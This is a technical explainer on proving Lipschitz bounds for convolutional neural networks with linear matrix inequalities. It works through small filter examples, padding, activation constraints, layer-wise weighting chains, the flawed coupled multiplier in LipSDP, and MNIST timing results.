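The symbol ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. This is the LMI for a single layer, in the arrangement that Pauli and colleagues use in their work on general architectures. One finite matrix condition replaces an inequality that had to hold for infinitely many combinations of states and inputs. (Readers who consult Gramlich and colleagues will find the two signs of the supply rate reversed in the text after their theorem. The proof needs +γ²|u|² and −|y|².)

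The unknowns are the entries of P₁ and P₂ and the number γ². A, B, C and D are known because the network is already trained. For the layer with a 3-by-3 kernel from 16 to 32 channels, M is a square matrix with 64 + 32 + 16 = 112 rows, and there are 2,609 unknowns.

These unknowns enter M only through sums and constant multiples, so averaging two solutions averages two positive semidefinite matrices, and the result is also positive semidefinite. The set of solutions is therefore convex. If the kernel were also unknown, M would contain products of unknowns, such as AᵀPA, and this argument would fail.

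The best provable bound comes from the semidefinite program

minimize γ² subject to M ⪰ 0, P₁ ⪰ 0 and P₂ ⪰ 0.

The program minimizes γ² rather than γ because γ² enters M linearly. Any solution of the constraints proves a valid bound, and the minimum gives the smallest bound provable with this kind of storage function for the chosen realization. For a convolution in the explicit form of Pauli and colleagues, a finite bound always exists. Since x₂ influences x₁ but x₁ does not influence x₂, one can choose a suitable P₁, then a large enough P₂, and then a large enough γ².

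The LMI covers every combination of x₁, x₂ and u, including combinations that never occur, such as two states of the redundant model with different values for a shared pixel. For that model, Gramlich and colleagues restrict the LMI to the states that inputs can produce.

### A filter on one axis

The smallest case is the filter y[i] = u[i] + u[i − 1], which adds each value to the one before it. Its state is x[i] = u[i − 1], so A = 0 and B = C = D = 1. There is only one storage function, Px², and the LMI becomes

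```
[ P − 1        −1      ]
[  −1      γ² − P − 1  ]   ⪰  0.
```

This LMI differs from that of the difference filter only in the sign of the off-diagonal entries. The condition is still (P − 1)(γ² − P − 1) ≥ 1 with both factors positive, and the smallest γ is still 2, attained at P = 2.

A larger γ allows more storage functions. At γ² = 5, every P between about 1.38 and 3.62 satisfies the condition. The interval shrinks as γ² falls, and at γ² = 4 only P = 2 remains. The loss at each step is then (x − u)².

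The frequency response confirms the value, because its peak is the Lipschitz constant of a linear filter on one axis over signals of all lengths. The response is the factor by which the filter scales a long sinusoidal signal of frequency ω. For this filter it is |1 + e^(−jω)| = 2|cos(ω/2)|, where j is the imaginary unit. The peak is 2, at ω = 0, so a constant signal is the worst case. This matches the loss (x − u)², which vanishes when neighbouring values are equal. The two methods agree because, as Pauli and colleagues note, the LMI is an exact test for layers with one axis. With two axes, it is sufficient but not necessary.

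### A filter on two axes

Now take the 2-by-2 kernel of ones, for which x₁⁺ = x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = u and y = x₁ + x₂ + u. Both storage matrices are single numbers, and the LMI reads

```
[ P₁ − 1       −1               −1          ]
[  −1      P₂ − P₁ − 1       −P₁ − 1        ]   ⪰  0.
[  −1       −P₁ − 1      γ² − P₁ − P₂ − 1   ]
```

One can find P₁ and P₂ by hand by guessing the worst input. All weights are positive, so a large constant image is the natural guess. With u = 1 everywhere, the states away from the edges settle at x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 2, and the output is 4, so no bound below 4 can hold for images of all sizes. If γ = 4 can be proved, the supply in this steady state is 16 − 16 = 0, and the same energy enters and leaves each pixel, so the loss is zero at (x₁, x₂, u) = (2, 1, 1). The quadratic form of a positive semidefinite matrix is zero only at vectors the matrix maps to zero, so the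 loss matrix must map (2, 1, 1) to zero. The first row then requires 2(P₁ − 1) − 1 − 1 = 0, which gives P₁ = 2. The second row gives P₂ = 8, and the third is satisfied with γ² = 16.

It remains to check that the loss is never negative. With these values it is

2x₁² + 8x₂² + 16u² − 2(x₂ + u)² − 8u² − (x₁ + x₂ + u)² = (x₁ − x₂ − u)² + 4(x₂ − u)²,

a sum of squares. This proves γ = 4.

The accounts for a specific picture show the cancellation in numbers. Take the 2-by-2 image used earlier, with 1 and 2 in the upper row and 3 and 4 in the lower row:

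| Position | From above, 2x₁² | From the left, 8x₂² | Supply, 16u² − y² | Downwards, 2(x₂ + u)² | To the right, 8u² | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 8 | 55 | 18 | 32 | 13 |
| [0, 2] | 0 | 32 | −4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| [1, 0] | 2 | 0 | 128 | 18 | 72 | 40 |
| [1, 1] | 18 | 72 | 156 | 98 | 128 | 20 |
| [1, 2] | 8 | 128 | −36 | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| [2, 0] | 18 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
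| [2, 1] | 98 | 0 | −49 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| [2, 2] | 32 | 0 | −16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 176 | 240 | 240 | 176 | 240 | 240 |

At each position, the three incoming amounts add up to the same total as the three outgoing ones. Summed over all positions, the energy passed down equals the energy received from above (176), and the energy passed right equals the energy received from the left (240). These terms cancel, so the total supply equals the total loss. Outside the image, the supply is negative because there is output but no input, and stored energy makes up for it. For this image, the squared norms are 30 for the input and 240 for the output, so the gain is √8 ≈ 2.83, well below 4.

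The gain comes close to 4 for large constant images. For an n-by-n image of ones, the input norm is n and the norm of the full output is 4n − 2, so the ratio is 4 − 2/n. It is 3 for n = 2, 3.8 for n = 10 and 3.98 for n = 100. The Lipschitz constant over images of all sizes is therefore exactly 4, which is the bound the LMI gives.

### Images of every size

The LMI contains A, B, C, D, P₁, P₂ and γ², but no image height or width. A larger image only adds more copies of the same pixel inequality to the sum, which has 1,024 copies for a 32-by-32 region and 12 million for a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The cancellation works for any number of rows and columns, so one solution of the LMI proves the bound for every image size. Gramlich and colleagues tested this on 100 random 3-by-3 kernels, and neither the bound nor the computing time changed as the images grew to 50 by 50 pixels.

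A bound that holds for every image size must be large enough for the worst case. For the all-ones kernel, the bound of 4 is slightly too high for an image of any fixed size, but the excess shrinks to zero as the image grows.

### Padding

The proof uses zero padding only to set the states along the top and left edges to zero. The bound holds for the full output, including the positions past the edge of the image where the states return to zero. "Same" padding and no padding keep only part of that output, so the bound holds for them too.

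Some networks pad the border with copies of pixels instead of zeros. The edge states are then nonzero and add energy that the input norm does not include, which can push the gain above γ. For example, a one-dimensional layer that only shifts its input by one position, y[i] = u[i − 1], has the bound γ = 1. If the missing value u[−1] is a copy of u[0], the input (1, 0) gives the output (1, 1), whose norm is √2.

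The remedy is to treat the copying as a separate step with its own gain. If no pixel occurs more than m times in the padded image, padding increases the squared norm by at most a factor of m, so √m·γ is a valid bound for the two steps together. Repeating the outermost pixels in a one-pixel border makes each corner pixel occur four times, which gives the bound 2γ. The bound is also 2γ when a one-pixel border mirrors the interior, as long as the image is at least four pixels wide and high. With repeated edges, no factor smaller than 2 is valid for all kernels, because a kernel that shifts the image by one row and one column reaches it.

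Circular padding wraps the image around horizontally and vertically. It also copies pixels but needs no extra factor. The state that leaves the last column is the same as the state that enters the first, so the edge terms cancel like the interior ones and γ remains valid.

The reverse does not hold, because a gain computed for circular padding can be too small for zero padding. On signals of length 3, the difference filter has a gain of √3 ≈ 1.73 with circular padding and about 1.85 with zero padding, while its bound for all lengths is 2. Circular padding allows fast computation with Fourier transforms, so *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) derives a bound for the zero-padded layer from the circular one. In practice, the difference between the two gains is often small. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*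 (2023) compares them for every convolutional layer of ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network, and reports a low error, which grew with kernel size and shrank with input size. The LMI needs no such correction, and *LipKernel* lists this as an advantage over methods that work only with circular padding.

### Other supply rates

Up to the last step, the proof does not depend on which supply rate it uses. Any quadratic supply rate s(u, y) = uᵀRu + 2yᵀHu + yᵀQy with symmetric R and Q leads to an LMI in P₁ and P₂, and a solution proves that the total supply is nonnegative. Different matrices express different properties:

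| Property | Supply rate for the differences |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound γ | γ²ΔuᵀΔu − ΔyᵀΔy |
| Incremental passivity | ΔuᵀΔy |
| Incremental passivity with margin ν | ΔuᵀΔy − νΔuᵀΔu |
| Weighted gain | ΔuᵀX₋Δu − ΔyᵀXΔy |

A layer is incrementally passive if the sum of ΔuᵀΔy over all positions is never negative, meaning that the output never changes in the opposite direction to the input overall. The input and output must have the same number of channels. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates*, a 2026 paper on systems in one time variable, uses 2uᵀy for passivity. The factor of 2 makes no difference because doubling the storage function compensates for it.

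For the filter y[i] = u[i] + u[i − 1], the loss is Px² − Pu² + u(x + u). It is nonnegative for all x and u only if P(1 − P) ≥ ¼, and P = ½ is the only solution. The loss is then ½(x + u)², so the filter is passive but has no margin. The 2-by-2 kernel of ones is not passive. Take the following image as the difference between two inputs:

```
 0   1  −1   0
 1  −1   0   1
−1   0   1  −1
 0   1  −1   0
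```

Multiplying each pixel by the output at its position and adding up the products gives −1.

*LipKernel* points out that a network with Lipschitz bound γ becomes incrementally passive when μ times its input is added to its output, provided μ is greater than γ. The added term contributes μ‖Δu‖² to the sum, while the original output can subtract at most γ‖Δu‖². For the all-ones kernel, any μ of at least 4 is enough.

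Weighted gains replace the single number γ² with a matrix. In the LMI, X₋ takes the place of γ²I, and X takes the place of the identity matrix that multiplies the output. Both are positive definite, and a solution proves

Σ ΔyᵀXΔy ≤ Σ ΔuᵀX₋Δu.

An engineer can use these matrices to describe which input changes are likely, or to give some output classes more importance than others. *LipKernel* calls networks that satisfy such an inequality (Q, R)-Lipschitz, where R weights the input and Q the output.

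Suppose a layer has two input channels and computes y = 3a + 4b at each position. Its Lipschitz constant is 5, so the ordinary bound is Δy² ≤ 25Δa² + 25Δb². Let X = 1 and let X₋ be diagonal with entries p and q. The LMI then requires (p − 9)(q − 16) ≥ 144 with both factors positive. The choice p = q = 25 gives the ordinary bound, but p = 10 and q = 160 also satisfies the LMI and gives the weighted bound Δy² ≤ 10Δa² + 160Δb². If only channel a changes, by 0.1, the output changes by 0.3. The ordinary bound limits this change to 0.5, and the weighted bound limits it to about 0.32. If only channel b changes, the weighted bound is much looser than the ordinary one. The choice of weights matters in a chain of layers, where the weights on one layer's output are also the weights on the next layer's input.

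## How are activations and further layers added to certify a whole network?

The single-layer LMI works because a linear layer maps each input difference to exactly one output difference. With an activation function, the output difference also depends on the input values. For example, two inputs to a ReLU that differ by 1 can give outputs that differ by anything from 0 to 1. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore replace the exact function with an inequality that its input and output differences always satisfy. A bound that holds for all differences satisfying the inequality also holds for the real network.

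### A quadratic constraint for the activation

Let Δz be the difference between two inputs to an activation function, and Δw the difference between the two outputs. A slope between 0 and 1 means that Δw lies between 0 and Δz, so Δw and the remainder Δz − Δw never have opposite signs:

Δw (Δz − Δw) ≥ 0.

If the input of a ReLU moves from −1 to 3, for example, then Δz = 4, Δw = 3 and the product is 3. For a single ReLU the inequality is exact, meaning that every pair (Δz, Δw) that satisfies it occurs somewhere on the graph. The pair Δz = 1 and Δw = 0.3 occurs when the input moves from −0.7 to 0.3. The inequality does not include the position on the graph, so it also omits any relation between neurons that receive related inputs.

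A layer with c output channels has c such inequalities at each pixel. Multiply the one for channel j by 2λⱼ, where λⱼ is any nonnegative number, and add them up. With the numbers λⱼ on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is

2 Δwᵀ Λ (Δz − Δw) ≥ 0.

This is the quadratic constraint, and Λ is its multiplier. The literature usually prints it in matrix form:

```
[ Δz ]ᵀ [ 0    Λ  ] [ Δz ]
[ Δw ]  [ Λ  −2Λ  ] [ Δw ]   ≥  0
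```

The constraint holds for every choice of nonnegative λⱼ, so the solver can pick the values that give the smallest bound.

For slopes between α and β, the constraint for one neuron becomes (Δw − αΔz)(βΔz − Δw) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use the range from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid. This range is valid but looser than necessary, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, as *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) points out. Using the range from 0 to ¼ divides the bound by 4 for each sigmoid layer.

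### The LMI for a convolution and its activation

Now place the activation function behind a convolution. Write x for the stacked states x₁ and x₂ at a pixel, u for the input, z = Cx + Du for the output of the convolution and w for the output of the activation function. All of these are differences between two runs, with the Δ left out. As in the weighted gain, a matrix X₋ weights the input and a matrix X weights the output. The energy lost at the pixel is then

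xᵀPx + uᵀX₋u − x⁺ᵀPx⁺ − wᵀXw.

This has to be nonnegative only for those w that the activation function can produce. The trick is to demand that the loss be at least as large as the constraint term:

xᵀPx + uᵀX₋u − x⁺ᵀPx⁺ − wᵀXw ≥ 2wᵀΛ(Cx + Du − w) for all x, u and w.

For differences that really occur, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the loss is too. The activation function itself no longer appears in the condition, and w is now a free variable like x and u. Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic form in x, u and w, which is nonnegative exactly when

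```
[ P − AᵀPA      −AᵀPB       −CᵀΛ   ]
[ −BᵀPA      X₋ − BᵀPB      −DᵀΛ   ]   ⪰  0.
[ −ΛC          −ΛD         2Λ − X  ]
```

Pauli and colleagues derived this LMI for signals with one axis and extended it to any number of axes in their work on general architectures. The LMI is linear in P, Λ, X₋ and X, so a solver can search for all of them together. For the layer with a 3-by-3 kernel that maps 16 channels to 32, the activation adds 32 unknowns for Λ and 32 rows to the matrix, for a total of 144 rows.

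Take the one-axis filter from before and put a ReLU behind it, y[k] = ReLU(u[k] + u[k − 1]). Here A = 0 and B = C = D = 1. With X₋ = γ² and X = 1, the LMI is

```
[  P       0      −Λ    ]
[  0    γ² − P    −Λ    ]   ⪰  0.
[ −Λ      −Λ    2Λ − 1  ]
```

The choice Λ = 1, P = 2 and γ² = 4 satisfies it, because the quadratic form is then 2(x − w/2)² + 2(u − w/2)². This proves the bound γ = 2, the same as without the ReLU. No other choice gives a smaller γ, because the smallest possible γ² for a given Λ is 4Λ²/(2Λ − 1), which is lowest at Λ = 1. The bound is also the true Lipschitz constant, because the filter's worst case is a constant signal and the ReLU leaves positive constant signals unchanged.

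Adding the ReLU does not worsen the bound here, and the same argument applies to every layer. If X is diagonal, one can choose Λ = X. The left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side then equals the loss of the convolution alone plus (w − z)ᵀX(w − z), which is never negative. Any bound proved for the convolution therefore still holds when the activation function is included. The lower slope limit can improve the bound only when another layer follows.

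### Passing a weighting matrix from layer to layer

Number the layers 1 to l and let Δyₖ be the difference at the output of layer k, with Δy₀ the difference between the two inputs to the network. The LMI for layer k, with Xₖ₋₁ as the input weight and Xₖ as the output weight, proves

Σ Δyₖᵀ Xₖ Δyₖ ≤ Σ Δyₖ₋₁ᵀ Xₖ₋₁ Δyₖ₋₁,

where the sums run over all pixels. The right-hand side for one layer is the left-hand side for the layer before it, so the inequalities form a chain. Set X₀ = γ²I at the input and X_l = I at the output. The two ends of the chain then give ‖Δy_l‖² ≤ γ²‖Δy₀‖², which is the Lipschitz bound for the whole network. The semidefinite program minimizes γ² over all the matrices Xₖ, Pₖ and Λₖ at once, with one LMI per layer.

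In this chain, Xₖ assigns to each difference at layer k an upper bound on the squared output difference that the remaining layers can produce from it. Pauli and colleagues derive the same chain through dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages, starting from the last. In principle, using the exact squared output difference as a function of the two signals at layer k would give the exact Lipschitz constant. That function is too complicated to compute, so they replace it with a quadratic one. For convolutional layers they also use the same matrix Xₖ at every pixel, which keeps the LMI small but can loosen the bound.

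A two-channel network shows why the matrices are useful. Its first layer has the 1-by-1 kernel diag(2, 1), which doubles channel 1. After a ReLU, the second layer has the kernel diag(1, 2), which doubles channel 2. Each kernel has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But each channel is doubled only once, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

A 1-by-1 kernel needs no state, so the blocks with P disappear from the LMIs. The last layer, with weight matrix W₂ and no activation, requires X₁ − W₂ᵀW₂ ⪰ 0, and X₁ = diag(1, 4) satisfies this with equality. For the first layer, choose Λ = diag(1, 4) as well. Its LMI then splits into one small matrix per channel:

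```
channel 1:  [ γ²  −2 ]        channel 2:  [ γ²  −4 ]
            [ −2   1 ]                    [ −4   4 ]
```

Both matrices are positive semidefinite exactly when γ² ≥ 4, so the chain proves the bound γ = 2. For the first layer, the matrix X₁ weights a squared change in channel 2 four times as heavily as a squared change in channel 1. If X₁ had to be a multiple of the identity matrix, it would have to be at least 4I, and the bound would go back to 4. This restriction gives the product of the layers' separate bounds. Multiples of the identity always give a valid chain, so the minimum over all chains is never worse than that product.

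This example would work with any activation function that does not enlarge differences. For one that needs the lower slope limit, build the absolute value from two ReLUs, |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). The weight matrices are W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, 1), both with spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1. Take X₁ = W₂ᵀW₂, which has all four entries equal to 1, and Λ = I. With γ² = 1, the LMI for the first layer reads

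```
[  1  −1   1 ]
[ −1   1  −1 ]   ⪰  0,
[  1  −1   1 ]
```

and its quadratic form is the square (u − w₁ + w₂)². This proves γ = 1. If u changes by Δu, the first ReLU changes by some fraction s₁Δu and the second by −s₂Δu. With both fractions between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed Δu in size. Had the proof assumed only that an activation does not enlarge differences, s₂ could be −1 and the output could change by 2Δu.

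The matrices can also be found one layer at a time. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes a method of the same name for fully connected networks, which solves a small LMI for each layer in order, keeping the previous layer's matrix fixed and looking ahead only to the next weight matrix. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that fast estimates of this kind give a feasible point of the LMI for the whole network, so the full minimization can only match or lower them. The same work uses such estimates to analyse networks in feedback loops, splitting the large LMI into one for the controlled system, whose size does not depend on the network, and one for the network. In the network's LMI, the chain can start from a general weighting matrix instead of γ²I.

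### Why the multiplier has to be diagonal

The original LipSDP allowed Λ to be non-diagonal. Fazlyab and colleagues reasoned that because all neurons share the same activation function, the slope limits should also apply between two different neurons i and j. Their Lemma 1 therefore adds a term to the multiplier for each pair of neurons. With n neurons, the solver then has on the order of n² unknowns instead of n, and this extra freedom lowers the computed bound.

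The lemma is false. In a single run, the points (z₁, w₁) and (z₂, w₂) of two neurons lie on the same graph, and the slope between them is between 0 and 1. But a Lipschitz bound concerns the differences between two runs, and (Δz₁, Δw₁) and (Δz₂, Δw₂) need not lie on a common graph, because each neuron starts from its own point on the curve. The proof in the appendix shifts the activation function to that starting point and so gets a different function for each neuron.

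Pauli, Koch and colleagues gave a counterexample with two ReLUs. In one run their inputs are 0 and 1, and in the other −1.5 and 0. The input differences are 1.5 and 1, and the output differences are 0 and 1. The coupled constraint requires

(Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0,

but the left-hand side is −1 · 1.5 = −1.5. (The full matrix expression is twice this, −3. The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.)

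They also showed what the error does to a bound. Their network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. With the coupled multiplier

```
T = [  1  −1 ]
    [ −1   1 ]
```

the weights of the first layer cancel, since T multiplied by (−1, −1)ᵀ is zero. The LMI then holds for every γ², however small, and would certify that the function is practically constant. The diagonal multiplier Λ = I gives γ = 1, slightly above the true value, while the product bound is 2.

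This is a more serious fault than looseness, because a number below the true Lipschitz constant is not a valid bound. It affects only LipSDP-Network, the variant that couples neurons. LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, with one per layer, use a diagonal Λ and remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues used these two variants to compare their method with others on networks trained to read handwritten digits. In their one-axis work, Pauli and colleagues connect the failure to a 2002 result by Kulkarni and Safonov that only linear operations preserve this kind of positivity between differences. The error was thus avoidable in 2019, and later papers on the method restrict Λ to diagonal matrices.

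### Rules for other layers

Most networks also contain layers that shrink the image, flatten it into a vector or add a shortcut around other layers. Each type has its own condition linking the input weight X₋ to the output weight X. The conditions below come from the work of Pauli and colleagues on general architectures:

| Layer | Condition | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | X₋ ⪰ μ²X | same X at every pixel |
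| Max pooling | X₋ ⪰ μ²X | X₋ and X diagonal |
| Flattening | diag(X₋, …, X₋) ⪰ X | none |
| Fully connected, no activation | X₋ − WᵀXW ⪰ 0 | none |
| Fully connected, with activation | two-block LMI with Λ | Λ diagonal |
| Residual | two-block LMI with Λ | Λ diagonal |
| GroupSort | X₋ ⪰ X ⪰ 0 | special form within each group |

**Pooling.** A pooling layer replaces each window of pixels with its average or maximum in each channel. Here μ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. For averages over non-overlapping windows of m pixels, μ = 1/√m, so 2-by-2 average pooling halves the bound. Average pooling is linear and treats all channels alike, so it works with any matrix X. One can also leave it out of the semidefinite program and multiply the final bound by μ, as Pauli and colleagues do for one-axis networks.

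Max pooling with non-overlapping windows has μ = 1. If the windows overlap, one pixel can be the maximum of several windows. With 3-by-3 windows that move two pixels at a time, a pixel can belong to four windows, so μ = 2.

Max pooling takes the maximum of each channel separately, so it preserves bounds that weight single channels but can break bounds that include products between channels. Suppose every entry of X is 1, so X measures the square of the sum of two channels. Suppose also that one two-pixel window is all zeros and another has pixels (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The channels sum to zero at every pixel, so the weighted input difference is zero. But max pooling turns the second window into (1, 1) and the first into (0, 0), so the weighted output difference is 4. The condition X₋ ⪰ X therefore does not suffice for this matrix, and only diagonal matrices are safe.

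The restriction loosens the certified bound. Adding max pooling over windows of two positions between the layers of the absolute-value network raises the true Lipschitz constant from 1 to √2 ≈ 1.41, but the smallest bound obtainable from the chain with a diagonal X is 2.

**Flattening and fully connected layers.** Before its final layers, an image classifier usually stacks all pixels into one vector. Flattening changes no values, so the weight on the vector can repeat X₋ once per pixel along the diagonal. In a network that Gramlich and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the last convolutional layer produces 16 by 16 pixels with five channels, or 1,280 numbers. A general weighting matrix for this vector would have 819,840 free entries, but the repeated 5-by-5 matrix has only 15. The image size now matters again, because the next layer's weight matrix has one column per entry of the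 vector.

A fully connected layer is a convolution without any axes. It has no state, and its weight matrix W takes the place of D:

```
[ X₋      −WᵀΛ   ]
[ −ΛW    2Λ − X  ]   ⪰  0.
```

The last layer normally has no activation and uses X₋ − WᵀW ⪰ 0, which is exact. Strided convolutions group several pixels into one position, so X₋ appears once for each pixel in the group, as with flattening. State-space layers, which some networks use for long sequences, already have matrices A, B, C and D and need no new rule.

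**Residual connections.** A residual layer adds its input to the output of a small network, y = u + W₂σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂. The simple bound is 1 plus the bound of the inner network. It assumes that the two paths always push in the same direction. Substituting Δy = Δu + W₂Δv into the weighted inequality, where v is the output of the activation function, gives the better condition

```
[   X₋ − X           −W₁ᵀΛ − XW₂   ]
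[ −ΛW₁ − W₂ᵀX       2Λ − W₂ᵀXW₂    ]   ⪰  0.
```

For the layer y = u − ReLU(u), the simple bound is 1 + 1 = 2. With X = Λ = 1, the matrix is diag(γ² − 1, 1), which proves γ = 1. This is correct, since the layer computes min(u, 0). The same derivation works when the inner network contains convolutions. If their centred kernels delay the output, the shortcut needs the same delay.

Some networks built for small Lipschitz constants use **GroupSort**, which divides the channels into groups and sorts the values in each. With groups of two it is called MaxMin. Sorting is not an entrywise function with slopes between 0 and 1, so the constraint for the ReLU does not apply. MaxMin can be written with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) tried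 this and obtained γ² = 2, although the true constant is 1 because sorting never enlarges a difference. The two ReLUs receive opposite inputs, so they are never both active, but the quadratic constraint treats them separately. If both had slope 1, the output would be (a, a), and changing a by 1 would change the output by √2.

The analysis therefore directly uses the facts that sorting does not increase the norm of the difference between two inputs and that it preserves the sum of each group. For each group, the weighting matrix has the form aI + bE, where E is the matrix of ones and a is nonnegative. The a term weights the squared norm of the difference, and the b term weights the square of the sum of its entries. Because sorting leaves that sum unchanged, b may be negative as long as X has no negative eigenvalue. This recovers the bound γ = 1 for MaxMin.

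Many convolutional networks apply batch normalization after a convolution, which shifts and rescales each channel. During training, the scale depends on the current batch of images, but at inference the software uses stored constants. For channel j it subtracts a mean mⱼ, divides by √(vⱼ + ε), multiplies by a learned factor sⱼ and adds a constant. Gramlich and colleagues do not include this layer in their definition of a network, but one can fold it into the convolution before applying the LMI by multiplying row j of every kernel matrix by sⱼ/√(vⱼ + ε). The subtracted mean and the added constant change only the bias. If vⱼ = 0.04 and sⱼ = 1, the factor is about 5, so a certificate that ignored it could be far too low. Layer normalization cannot be folded in this way because it recomputes its mean and variance for every input, so it is not a fixed linear scaling.

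### One large LMI or many small ones

LipSDP does not use intermediate matrices Xₖ. It adds up the constraints of all layers and puts them into a single LMI. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers, it reads

```
[  γ²I      −W₁ᵀΛ₁         0         ]
[ −Λ₁W₁      2Λ₁        −W₂ᵀΛ₂       ]   ⪰  0.
[   0       −Λ₂W₂     2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃    ]
```

Splitting this matrix into layers does not change the smallest γ, even though the proof must then link consecutive layers using only a quadratic function of a single layer's output. Pauli and colleagues proved that whenever the large LMI holds for some γ and some multipliers, there are matrices Xₖ for which all the layer-wise LMIs hold with the same γ and multipliers. Conversely, the layer-wise LMIs imply the large one because each Xₖ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels when the layers' quadratic forms are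 added.

The proof constructs the matrices from the last layer backwards. It uses the Schur complement, a standard tool for removing one block of variables from a matrix inequality. Write S for the bottom right block, 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃, and suppose it is positive definite. For given values of the other variables, the quadratic form is smallest at one particular w₂. Inserting that w₂ leaves an inequality in u and w₁ alone:

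```
[  γ²I       −W₁ᵀΛ₁   ]
[ −Λ₁W₁     2Λ₁ − X₁  ]   ⪰  0,      X₁ = W₂ᵀΛ₂ S⁻¹ Λ₂W₂.
```

This is the LMI for the first layer. The LMI for the second layer, with X₂ = W₃ᵀW₃, holds because X₁ is the smallest matrix that satisfies it. In a deeper network, the same step removes one layer at a time. If S has zero eigenvalues, the proof first rotates the coordinates to separate them from the nonzero ones. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row and column, so the proof can delete both and continue.

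*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had reached an equivalent result using graph theory. In the large matrix, only neighbouring layers share nonzero blocks. One large condition on a matrix with this pattern is equivalent to several smaller conditions on overlapping blocks, and both forms give the same bound.

For very deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues instead proposed computing a separate Lipschitz bound for each group of layers and multiplying the results. This restricts the weighting matrix at every cut to a multiple of the identity, which raises the bound from 2 to 4 in the two-channel example. The exact splitting leaves the matrices Xₖ free, so one can cut the network anywhere without changing the bound. Pauli and colleagues divided a 32-layer network into 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 parts and obtained the same bound each time, with only the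 computing time changing.

Gramlich and colleagues certified convolutional networks with one LMI by combining all convolutional layers into a single two-axis system, with the activation functions connected to it in a feedback loop. The Schur-complement argument still applies if the storage matrices in that LMI keep the layers separate, because neighbouring layers then share only the signal between them. The formulation also allows storage matrices that couple the states of different layers, and the argument does not cover that case. Even so, the joint and layer-wise LMIs gave the same bounds in the experiments of Pauli and colleagues on networks with 2 to 16 convolutional layers.

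One can also write every convolution as a Toeplitz matrix and apply LipSDP to the resulting fully connected network. The splitting theorem then holds in full, but each Xₖ must cover the whole image and can link any two pixels, and every pixel has its own multipliers. The compact LMIs instead use one small Xₖ and one Λₖ for all pixels. This restriction means they can produce a larger bound for an image of fixed size.

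## How tight are the bounds on trained networks, and what do they cost?

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a bound in a fraction of a second. A semidefinite program can take hours, which is worthwhile only if its bound is clearly smaller. Three such programs are alternatives to the product bound. LipSDP writes every convolution as a Toeplitz matrix and treats the whole network as fully connected. CLipSDP (convolutional LipSDP) is the later name for the method of Gramlich and colleagues, which puts the Roesser models of all convolutional layers into one LMI. GLipSDP (general LipSDP) keeps the Roesser models but gives each layer its own LMI, linked by the matrices Xₖ.

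### Handwritten digits, 2023

Gramlich and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has a 9-by-9 convolution and a 5-by-5 convolution, each with five output channels, followed by fully connected layers with 50 and 10 neurons. ReLUs separate the layers. The convolutions use no padding, so the image shrinks to 20 and then 16 pixels a side, and flattening gives 1,280 numbers. After 14 passes through the training data, the network misclassified 0.88% of the test digits.

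LipSDP could not handle this network, so the test was repeated on digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, which cut the number of neurons from 5,434 to 686. Both programs ran on Mosek, a commercial solver.

| Image size | Method | Bound γ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | CLipSDP | 23.9 | 82.7 s |
| 14 by 14 | LipSDP | 12.0 | 334 s |
| 14 by 14 | Product bound | 43.0 | 0.01 s |
| 28 by 28 | CLipSDP | 18.9 | 1,550 s |
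| 28 by 28 | LipSDP | out of memory | – |
| 28 by 28 | Product bound | 47.3 | 0.6 s |

On the small images, LipSDP took four times as long as CLipSDP and proved a bound half as large. On the full images, the only other bound available for comparison was the product bound. CLipSDP took 26 minutes and gave a bound 2.5 times smaller.

A smaller image gives a shorter flattened vector, so the first fully connected layer needs a different weight matrix. The two image sizes therefore require different networks, and the drop from 23.9 to 18.9 can't be attributed to image size.

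CLipSDP's solver time rises from 82.7 to 1,550 seconds, probably because the LMI for the fully connected part has a row for each of the 1,280 flattened values and 60 more for the neurons that follow.

With LipSDP, the whole problem grows with the image size. In a test on single random kernels, Gramlich and colleagues estimated that LipSDP's computing effort rose with roughly the eleventh power of the image's side length, so doubling the height and width would multiply the effort by about 2,000.

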